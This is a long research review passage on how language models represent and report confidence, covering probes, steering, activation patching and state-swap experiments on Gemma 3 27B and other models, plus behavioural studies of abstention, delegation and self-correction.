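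In long reasoning, too, a classifier that uses only the text does almost as well as a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on hard maths. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Adding the probe's score to these features improved the results, so the probe provided some information that the features did not. In most of Ghosh and colleagues' tests on factual questions, a classifier that only weighted the words in the prompt matched the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

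Kirin tested a probe on Ouro-RLTT as the model solved logic puzzles. The probe used the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for log-probability confidence. But on 1,164 further questions, log-probability confidence and simple question features together did about as well as the hidden states. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that question difficulty could not explain the result. The probe gave the right answer a higher score 74% of the time. However, a language model trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the visible text.

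### New data and different training labels

Probes often fail on data unlike their training data. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that correctness probes trained on different tasks had little similarity and did not transfer. Ying and colleagues caution that such failures don't rule out a shared signal. Their probes for ordinary factual, logical and ethical statements mostly worked on one another's data, but did little better than chance when a model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all these types of data worked on all of them, which shows that there was a shared direction the separately trained probes had missed.

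Two probes can also give opposite results on the same hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues compared wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable with ones that another attempt could have fixed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the usual correctness probe gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score in 76% of pairs. A probe with different labels and a different training procedure did so in only 40%, so neither ordering can simply be taken as the model's own judgment.

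A probe that predicts correctness in its training data may follow something else once a conversation continues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on models' first answers and applied it unchanged after a user replied. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both at first and when asked again. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A signal of truth should not have risen on repeated errors. Tran suggests that the score follows persistence, the tendency to keep an answer, although on questions outside the probe's training data the pattern held clearly only for this model. Meanwhile, the model's confidence ratings fell as the conversation went on, and P(True) barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer.

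### Information the model may not use

Even when a probe works on new data, the model may not use the direction the probe reads. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one type of truth made the model favour correct answers more strongly, whereas steering along the direction that worked across all types slightly reduced performance. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) steered along a difficulty probe's direction, which changed the probe's output but not the length of the model's reasoning. Stronger steering might have changed the length, but a change in a probe's output does not by itself show a change in behaviour.

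*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a model relies on what a probe reads. The method splits hidden states into many features and ranks them on two lists, one by contribution to the probe and the other by influence on the model's output. Researchers then separately remove the features that rank highly on both lists, those that rank highly only on the probe list, and a random set of the same size. If the model relies on what the probe reads, removing the shared features should change its behaviour more than removing the probe-only features.

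A probe's output also reflects the thousands of graded answers it was trained on. Suppose a hidden state represents that a question is about deputy finance ministers in the 1930s. The probe may output 20% because the model usually got such questions wrong in the training data. The model represents the topic, but may never have had the grades or estimated its own chance of success. If it made no such estimate and writes "90% confident", its rating is badly wrong, but it has not concealed or failed to express an estimate of 20%.

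## Changing the hidden state to see whether the rating changes

Researchers have to change a hidden state to find out whether a model uses it when writing a rating. Kumaran and colleagues did this in several ways with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to learn when the model computes its confidence and what that confidence consists of.

### One prompt and two hypotheses

Suppose Gemma has answered "Uruguay" to the question about the first football World Cup. The researchers put the question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and then instructions to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the next token the model writes is the start of its rating. The table lists the positions that matter for the experiments.

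| Position | Text at that position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-answer position | The colon before "Uruguay" | Its final hidden state sets the probabilities for the answer's first token |
| Last answer token | "Uruguay", or its last fragment | The model has now read the whole answer |
| Post-answer position | The line break | The model has read the answer but not the request for a rating |
| Control position | The token after the line break | An effect here would suggest that any change near the answer alters the rating |
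| Rating position | The final colon | Its final hidden state sets the rating |

Under the just-in-time hypothesis, Gemma computes its confidence only at the end of the prompt, using the question and answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result nearby and retrieves it when it produces the rating.

Both hypotheses predict that changing the hidden state at the rating position will change the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that the line break holds a confidence signal that affects the rating, because hidden states there cannot depend on later instructions. The prompt's opening sentence mentions that the model gave the answer earlier, which might hint that a check is coming. The experiments can therefore show at most that Gemma evaluates answers without being explicitly asked to.

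Each of the ten phrases begins with a different token, so the researchers could read the rating from its first token. They recorded how often the phrase changed and how far the rating moved, using the middle of each phrase's range (95% for "Almost certain"). They also measured how much the original phrase's score exceeded the average score of the other nine.

### Steering at each position

To build a steering vector, the researchers took 50 correct answers, 25 rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". They subtracted the average hidden state of the low-rated group from that of the high-rated group, separately for each layer and position. They scaled the vector to 6% or 15% of the length of a typical hidden state. Then they added or subtracted it while Gemma processed 200 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones.

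At the post-answer position, adding the vector raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the rating position, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Cached retrieval predicts this order, because the signal would form after the answer and later move to the end of the prompt. Steering had no effect on the ratings at the control position or at an earlier colon within the instructions. It did change them at the last answer token, but the researchers set that result aside because changing a token in the answer could alter the answer's meaning.

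Steering can also change a model's output by creating hidden states that never occur in normal use. Gemma's states at the line break are almost parallel across questions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.998 and 1. The weaker push kept the steered states within this range, at 0.999, but the stronger push moved them outside it, to between 0.992 and 0.994. Kumaran and colleagues nevertheless describe all their interventions as within the natural range. Equally large departures at the control position did not change the ratings, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the changes seen at the line break.

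### Restoring and erasing a single state

For the patching experiment, the researchers first damaged the answer. They replaced the initial vectors of all the answer tokens with averages from 100 other prompts, so that Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was. On 200 questions with high ratings, confidence fell to the lowest class and the chosen phrase changed every time. They then restored one original hidden state, at one layer and position, and left the rest of the damage in place. They measured the recovery as

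recovery = (restored − damaged) / (original − damaged)

At layer 25, restoring the post-answer state recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the control state recovered −1.4%. If a rating had dropped from 95% to 5%, recovering 24.3% of the drop would raise it to about 27%. Restoring the state at the rating position in late layers inevitably recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, because Gemma computes the rating directly from that state.

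This shows that the line break holds something that helps produce a high rating. That could be a stored evaluation or information about the answer itself. If the restored state passed on to later positions that the answer was "Uruguay", the model could evaluate that answer from scratch there, as in the just-in-time hypothesis.

The researchers also tested whether removing the information in a hidden state disrupts the ratings. In otherwise normal prompts, they replaced one hidden state with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers. Replacing the state at the post-answer position partly disrupted the ratings, most at layer 25. Replacing it at the rating position did so after layer 30, and replacing it at the control position had no effect. They argue that the average does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce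 "mediocre". This is in some tension with steering, which treats confidence as a direction along which states can be more or less confident. But the test works whether or not the average represents medium confidence, because the average is the same for every question and can't carry information about any one answer.

### Swapping states between questions

Adding a steering vector can be expected to move the ratings, because the vector contains whatever distinguishes high-rated answers from low-rated ones. A similar vector moved ratings in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. In the swap experiment, the researchers instead replaced the hidden state at the line break in one prompt with the state at the line break in another, so they did not need to construct a vector.

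Suppose Gemma rates its answer "Uruguay" as "Almost certain" and the name it gives for a deputy finance minister in 1931 as "No chance". The researchers could take the hidden state that followed "Uruguay" and insert it after the minister's name, leaving the text of the second prompt unchanged. The rating of the name should rise if the inserted state carried an evaluation, but would have no reason to rise if the state carried only the content of the first prompt.

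As a control, the researchers compared each swap with one between answers that had similar ratings. They gave each of 400 high-rated prompts a state from another high-rated prompt and, separately, one from a low-rated prompt. They did the same with 400 low-rated prompts, drawn with repeats from the 221 available. They also matched the two prompts in each swap for length, so that on average the questions differed by about three tokens and the answers by about half a token.

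Inserting states from low-rated prompts lowered high ratings, and inserting states from high-rated prompts raised low ones. Both changes were larger than those from the matched swaps. The effect peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the rating position had the same effect at later layers, and swaps at the control position had none. The increases are especially informative because it is hard to see why a state that merely clashed with the rest of the prompt would make a doubtful answer look right, or why it would do so only when it came from a high-rated prompt. Such a clash might well make an answer look wrong, so it could explain the decreases.

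The swap is therefore good evidence that the rating depends on this hidden state, but it does not show what the state represents. The researchers matched the prompts for length, not for topic or difficulty, so the state after "Uruguay" might have carried information that the question was easy. Swapping states between questions that outsiders find equally easy but Gemma rates differently would help show whether the state carries more than how easy the question is.

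### Blocking the route to the rating

If Gemma retrieves a stored evaluation, the rating position must get it from another position. To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention by setting to zero the weight with which one position draws on another. They first used the usual prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and then a much shorter one that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 soon after the line break. For the short prompt, they blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time on 500 questions, and the table gives the largest effects.

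| Prompt | Which position can no longer draw on what | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Rating position on the post-answer position | About 21% |
| Short | Rating position on the question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | Rating position on the control position | About 10% |
| Short | Post-answer position on the answer | About 20% |
| Long | Rating position on the question and answer | About 10% |
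| Long | Rating position on the post-answer position | No effect |
| Long | All later positions on the post-answer position | 20% |
| Long | All later positions on the answer | 70% |
| Long | All later positions except the post-answer position on the answer | 40% |

With the short prompt, the results match cached retrieval. Cutting the rating position off from the question and answer had no more effect than cutting it off from the control token. Cutting it off from the line break changed twice as many ratings, mostly when the block covered layers 30 to 36. Cutting the line break off from the answer had its effect earlier, at layers 22 to 28. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and from there to the final colon.

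With the long prompt, the researchers found no direct route from the line break to the final colon. They suggest that the signal travels through the instruction tokens instead, which would explain why ratings did change when they blocked every later position from attending to the line break.

The last two rows of the table complicate this. When nothing after the answer could draw on it, 70% of ratings changed. Letting only the line break after the answer draw on it reduced this to 40%, so the line break can pass on much of the information the rating needs. But 40% is still four times the change from the control block. The instruction tokens, which come after the request for a rating has begun, apparently add information by drawing on the answer directly. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their results rule out just-in-time computation, but the results more clearly rule out that the whole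 evaluation takes place at the final colon. Part of it could still take place while the model processes the instructions, and the researchers allow, in discussing the partial recovery from patching, that cached retrieval may be one of several mechanisms.

### What the stored state contains

The simplest candidate for the stored signal is the probability Gemma gave to the words in its answer. To test this, the researchers calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first token's value and last token's value. The best single measure explained 10.1% of the variance in ratings on new questions, and all six together explained 10.0%.

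They then added the hidden state at the post-answer position to the same regression and calculated the gain:

gain = R²(log-probabilities and hidden state) − R²(log-probabilities)

Adding the hidden state to the log-probabilities raised the R² for predicting ratings by at most 0.38, at layer 40, to about 0.48. Another analysis in the same work found an R² of about 0.75 using the post-answer state alone. The figures differ partly because the 0.75 includes any variance that the log-probabilities also explain. The regressions also used different penalties on large weights. The researchers tuned the penalty for the 0.75 but fixed a weak one in advance for the 0.38, so the second regression probably fitted some noise in its 2,400 training questions. If the R² is 0.75 for the hidden state alone and 0.10 for the log-probabilities alone, the gain with a tuned penalty should be at least 0.65, so 0.38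 is probably an underestimate.

Steering the hidden state at the pre-answer position, restoring it or replacing it with an average did not affect the ratings. That state produces the first token of the answer, so we might expect a rating that only reflected the strength of that choice to depend on it. The result also suggests that the rating depends on an evaluation of the finished answer, as in a second-order account.

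Gemma's ratings predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability, so the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues call "richer" than the log-probabilities isn't more accurate. A high R² also doesn't show that the hidden state contains an evaluation of the answer, because the state contains information about the question too, and Gemma may give higher ratings on some topics than on others. The researchers did not compare the hidden state with a classifier that sees only the text. In most of Ghosh and colleagues' tests on factual questions, such a classifier did as well as the probes. The signal may not be mainly about correctness either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the state at this position already encodes whether the model will later withhold its answer.

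### Other models, tasks and formats

When Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, the effects appeared in the same order, first at the line break and later at the final colon. The order was also the same in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering moved its ratings less. Qwen seldom used the ends of the scale, so its "high" and "low" groups were answers rated "Likely" and "Unlikely".

Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, is a harder test because it produces a long chain of thought before its answer. When the researchers damaged the question and the whole response, including the reasoning, restoring the post-answer state still brought back a substantial part of the confidence. Swapping states also changed the ratings, mainly by raising low ones. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", so there was little room to raise high ratings and there were few low ones to test.

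However, replacing Magistral's state at the line break after the answer with an average had no effect. In probes, information about the rating built up over the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the line break. The rating position could have obtained the information from the reasoning instead. In this model, the stored state can change the rating but is not necessary for producing one.

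The researchers also repeated the patching, averaging and swap experiments with Gemma on BigMath, a set of maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On MMLU, where Gemma's ratings were mostly high, the swaps tended to raise low ratings, but this could have been due to chance.

The answers in the main experiments were only a few tokens long. An essay or a computer program can be partly right and partly wrong, and the experiments don't show whether a model would store a single evaluation at the end of such an answer. All six researchers disclose that they work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. Qwen and Magistral come from other companies, and anyone can repeat the experiments on all three models because their weights are public.

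It is also unclear how much the exact wording of the request matters, since the researchers tested only one wording for each format. Their prompts for phrases and for numbers are identical up to the line break, so the post-answer state for a given question and answer is the same in both, and any disagreement between the two ratings must arise later. Such disagreements can be large. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, ratings from 0 to 100 were 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet in 26.8% of those cases the same model declined to answer when a wrong answer would lose it points. If the models store an evaluation after each answer, its influence on what they write must vary considerably with the request.

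Interventions in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* also had very different effects in different answer formats. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes, in which the clues sometimes leave the answer open. They used a transcoder, a tool trained to break the computation in the model's middle layers into many separate features, and picked the 20 features that did most to make the model write "might" or "could". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of the 34 cases in which the model had wrongly used words of certainty. When the model could say "I don't know", strengthening them corrected 30 of 82 errors. When it had to choose a number from 1 to 5, strengthening them corrected 1 of 241.

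The features lowered the expected rating slightly. But before the intervention, the model already gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, so a moderate intervention was not enough to change the number it wrote. A hidden state can therefore affect how a model describes its uncertainty in words while barely changing its numerical rating.

### Tracing the output of a probe

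In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's uncertainty comes from the same parts of the network as its answers. Instead of ratings, they used P(IK), the estimated probability that the model knows the answer. They had each of eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, answer every question 32 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they left the model's own weights unchanged.

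Their main method was causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Take the question "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" The researchers replaced the initial vectors of the name with zeros, which lowered both the probability of the right answer and the probe's output. They then restored one hidden state at a time and checked whether the two recovered together. If m is the probability of the answer's correct first token and p is the probe's output, they predicted that

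(m restored − m damaged) / (m original − m damaged) = (p restored − p damaged) / (p original − p damaged)

For example, suppose damaging the name lowers the probe's output from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0. If restoring one state raises the probe's output halfway, to 0.5, the probability of the right answer should also rise halfway, to 0.4.

The prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases. In 403 of 414 tests on individual questions, it did better than would be expected if the restored locations were shuffled. There were exceptions within questions. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B who owns Google Street View and restored the state at the word "Google" in the question, the model became less likely to say "Google", but the probe's output rose.

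They also removed whole components by setting their output to zero, using trivia and exam questions as well. When they removed one component at a time, the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The median R² was only 0.33, though, and some combinations had an R² below 0, which is worse than predicting the average every time. In another version, they removed random sets of components and estimated each component's contribution to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two contributions were related in 31 of 32 tests, with R² values from 0.06 to 0.53.

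Teplica and colleagues conclude that models produce uncertainty and answers largely in the same parts of the network, but some of this overlap follows from the experiment's design. The probe reads the same vector that the model turns into probabilities for the answer's first token, so any intervention that fully restores this vector restores both outputs, however the model computed them. Only partial recoveries can show whether the model computes both in the same place. In those cases, information about uncertainty and about the answer often reached the end of the question through different layers. Blanking out a name would also lower any sensible estimate of the chance of success, including one based only on how familiar the name is.

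The result also concerns a different signal from the one Kumaran and colleagues studied. The probes read the position just before the answer, where interventions on Gemma 3 27B did not change its ratings. A model could produce a signal there as part of finding the answer and then base its rating on a separate evaluation made afterwards.

### Components that push ratings up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high ratings on wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt with the correct answer in its place. They selected the cases where this substitution made the rating fall sharply, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

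Next, they compared the two runs to find which attention heads and feed-forward components carried the difference to the rating position. Most were feed-forward components in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two sets. To check that the components mattered, they cut 3,000 of Qwen's roughly 528,000 connections between components. This removed 75% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones in the selected cases.

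The researchers then tried other substitutes for the model's answer. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The four substitutes were "politician", which is correct, "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across the selected questions, each kind of substitute lowered the preference for high numbers by between 7.7 and 8.7 on the scale of the model's scores. They conclude that these components respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it is correct.

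For "politician" and "priest", this may only reflect ignorance, since the model had got the question wrong and may have been unable to tell the correct answer from another occupation. Ignorance does not explain why "board game", which is not an occupation, did no worse than the correct answer. But the selection of cases matters, because the researchers had kept only questions on which the correct answer lowered the rating. When they repeated the search on questions where the correct answer raised it, the top ten were entirely different and were mostly attention heads. These models can therefore give a correct answer a higher rating even when they failed to produce it themselves.

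Weakening the first set of components made the ratings much better calibrated. In Llama, replacing the components' outputs with averages lowered the expected calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018. But Platt scaling, which passes the original ratings through a fitted curve and does not use hidden states, lowered the error to 0.008, so better calibration does not mean the new ratings were better informed.

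Zhao and colleagues also compared the components behind Qwen's high ratings with those that helped it retrieve its answers. The two top-ten lists had a reported similarity score of 0.18, which corresponds to three shared components. Teplica and colleagues found a different result for P(IK), but the two studies traced different outputs. Zhao and colleagues traced the rating itself, and only when it was badly wrong. They also changed the components only at the rating position, so their experiments do not test whether the model had stored an evaluation earlier. Such an evaluation could raise or lower the rating even while later components push most ratings towards the top of the scale.

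## Whether models act on the same internal confidence

Even if a model's confidence rating depends on a hidden state, the model could just be repeating a habit learned from its training text about when people say "almost certain" and when they hedge. Steering or swapping the states behind that habit would still change the rating. This explanation is harder to defend if the same states also affect the model's choices, such as whether to answer at all.

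Researchers who study confidence in animals have to rely on the animals' choices, because animals can't give ratings. They give an animal a memory or perception task of varying difficulty and let it opt out of some trials. An animal that mostly opts out of trials it would have failed may be responding to its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which stimuli are hard, just as a model may have learned which questions are hard.

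Suppose half of a model's questions look easy and half look hard. On easy-looking questions, it gives a high rating 80% of the time and, independently, chooses to answer 80% of the time. On hard-looking questions, it does each 20% of the time. Overall, the model answers 68% of the questions it rates highly and 32% of the rest, even though the rating and the choice are linked only through how easy the question looks. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing questions of equal difficulty, but only if they measure difficulty well. If they put a quarter of each kind in the wrong group, the model will still answer 75% of the highly rated questions in the "easy" group and 46% of the others in that group.

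### Handing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test into the Delegate Game. A model first sees how a fictional teammate did on 50 questions. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers each one or hands it to the teammate, aiming for the highest joint score. The model never rates its confidence. Ackerman had already given the model the same questions in an ordinary test to find out which ones it could answer.

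He tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four sets of questions, made up of science problems and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. His main measure was the partial correlation between whether the model had been right in the ordinary test and whether it chose to answer in the game. A partial correlation is what remains after removing what other variables predict about both. These variables included the question's topic and length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The highest partial correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the remaining variation in its choices. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

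Correctness is only a rough guide to how sure a model was, so for models that reveal their probabilities, Ackerman also used entropy, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the options share it evenly. Most of these models were more likely to hand over high-entropy questions, and the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

Surface features often predicted the choices as well as these measures did, or better. The models also misused the surface features, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. Several models, for example, delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at answering them. Ackerman also asked for confidence ratings instead of choices. Compared with the game choices, the ratings mostly followed surface features more closely and entropy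 less closely. Choices may therefore be better evidence of an internal signal than ratings are.

Low correlations can have causes other than a weak signal. Some models hesitated to hand over questions even when the teammate had a perfect record. On the questions they kept, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they gave in the ordinary test, so the signal may have changed too. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with the teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another.

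A model could also do well without assessing its confidence. If it chooses between one letter for delegating and other letters for the answers, it will choose to delegate more often when no answer has a high probability. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model chose only whether to answer, and was shown the question again if it chose to answer. The correlations were smaller but mostly remained.

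### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a four-phase experiment and additional controls. In the first phase, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 80B and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured each model's confidence from its log-probabilities, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also showed each model its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining. Because they measured confidence before adding this option, the decision to abstain could not have influenced the measurements.

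GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Of those it answered, it got 69.1% right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in the first phase. Near the point where it was equally likely to answer or abstain, a rise of 0.1 in log-probability confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. The paper puts that point at 77% confidence, but its coefficients for a regression on confidence alone imply about 56%.

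The researchers considered three other explanations for the choices. They measured difficulty by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options shuffled. They measured how closely Wikipedia text matched each question to estimate how accessible the knowledge was. They also summarised each question's wording and topic in ten numbers taken from a separate language model. In a single regression with all these variables and confidence on a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99 on GPT-4o's abstentions, about ten times that of any other variable.

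They then tested whether the ratings helped predict abstention too. The table gives each regression's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors don't help and 1 if the fit is perfect. The controls are the three alternatives just described.

| Model | Questions abstained on | Controls only | Controls and log-probability confidence | Controls and rating | Controls and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
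| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In every model, the ratings helped predict abstention even after accounting for log-probability confidence and the controls. But they were poor at predicting which answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence. The ratings and the abstentions evidently share something beyond a good estimate of correctness. Most of the variation in whether the models abstained remains unexplained, even with all the predictors included.

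The abstain option competes with the answers here, as the delegate option does in Ackerman's main game, so log-probability confidence might predict abstention without the model assessing anything. That would not explain the extra contribution of the ratings. Abstentions are also a little ambiguous, because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model that abstained may have judged the options to be wrong instead of doubting its own choice. Kumaran later had models answer first and then decide whether to show or withhold the answer.

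### Steering the decision to abstain

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an option. They built the steering vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In half of them, the best answer's probability was far above that of the abstain option, and in the other half the gap was small. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention from about 28% to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

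To find out how the vector worked, they used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the rest. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The first share was 71.0% when they controlled for difficulty.

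The analysis is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the abstain option's probability is higher than every answer's. The researchers built the vector from the gap between these probabilities and also measured shifts in confidence by the change in that gap. A vector that only made the digit 5 more or less likely would change the gap too, and the researchers would have counted this as a shift in confidence. The vector probably does more than that, since it worked best in the middle layers and the two groups of questions also differed in the probability of the best answer (0.64 and 0.29 on average). But we can't tell from the experiment whether the vector changes confidence in an answer or a general readiness to abstain.

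It also leaves open whether the vector would change the ratings. Earlier interventions on the same model affected ratings when they changed the state after the answer, but not when they changed the state just before it. Those experiments used free-form questions, so the two sets of results may not be comparable. A direct test would steer Gemma at one position and record both its rating and its choice.

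The model's state before it answers may contain information about abstention that the two confidence measures don't capture. A probe on states from the first phase predicted Gemma's later abstentions even after the researchers accounted for both measures, with an AUROC of 0.77. They don't know what the extra information is.

### Following a threshold but ignoring the stakes

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. The models abstained more often as T rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, adding log-probability confidence to a regression of abstention on T raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

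A model that followed the instruction exactly would give a point of confidence and a point of threshold equal weight. One extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma almost ignored the original prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and its 0.66 comes from the most effective of 20 rewordings of that prompt.

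Models do much worse when they have to work out the threshold from the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If c is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

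Answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The ten models tested answered almost every question on a very hard exam whatever the penalty, and their confidence ratings barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the models' ratings and used the results to override the models' choices about when to abstain. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score on the exam. But the scores were still below zero, which is what a model would have scored by always abstaining. The improvement shows that the models should have abstained more, but not that their ratings were good enough to identify which questions to answer.

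*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar insensitivity in seven open-weight models. The models could answer a question themselves or take a penalty for waiting to consult an expert, whose accuracy the prompt stated. A right answer from either source earned 1 point. When the penalty was 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, less than the 0 it would get for answering wrongly itself. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 did so on more than half the questions.

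All seven models consulted an expert more often when their log-probability confidence was lower. But when help was free and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the consulting rate changed by −4 to +6 percentage points, while the scoring rule implied a rise of 42 to 72 points. This happened even though the models could read and compare the numbers almost perfectly.

These failures are compatible with the results on abstention. A model may decline the questions it is least confident about but keep the same confidence cutoff when the stakes change. It would then be acting on its confidence, but its choices would often lower its score.

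### Flagging and revising wrong answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct (Y or N), and asked it to answer the question again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the second. Some of this gain may have come from reasoning, which the researchers had forbidden in the first answers but which often appeared in the second.

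Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for predicting Gemma's behavior from different signals. The fifth column combines several signals observable from outside the model, including, where they apply, whether the first answer was right and how strongly Gemma preferred Y to N. The last column uses a probe on the hidden state at the post-answer position, the line break after the answer.

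| Predicted event | Cases | Log-probability | Rating | Combined outside signals | Post-answer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma flags its answer | 7,223 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma flags its answer (wrong answers only) | 1,764 | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Gemma changes its answer (wrong answers only) | 1,764 | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The new answer is right (changed wrong answers only) | 856 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

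The paper is inconsistent about the second row. Its main text gives 0.481 for log-probabilities and 0.737 for ratings, and one figure gives 0.892 for the hidden state. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but in both versions log-probabilities are close to useless, ratings do better and the hidden state does best.

This pattern favours a second-order account, in which confidence comes from an evaluation of the finished answer. If the signal that chose the answer also determined the rating and the verdict, Gemma should have flagged the wrong answers it had produced with low probability. Instead, the rating and the verdict were related to each other, but neither was closely related to that probability. The timing also fits this account, since the probe score was taken from the post-answer state, before the request to check the answer, and had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma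 then preferred Y to N.

A defender of a first-order account could object that the average log-probability of an answer's tokens is a poor measure of the signal that determined the answer, since the average also depends on wording. The rating and the verdict also answer similar questions, how likely the answer is to be right and whether it is right, so their agreement is not surprising. A learned way of talking about confidence could produce both.

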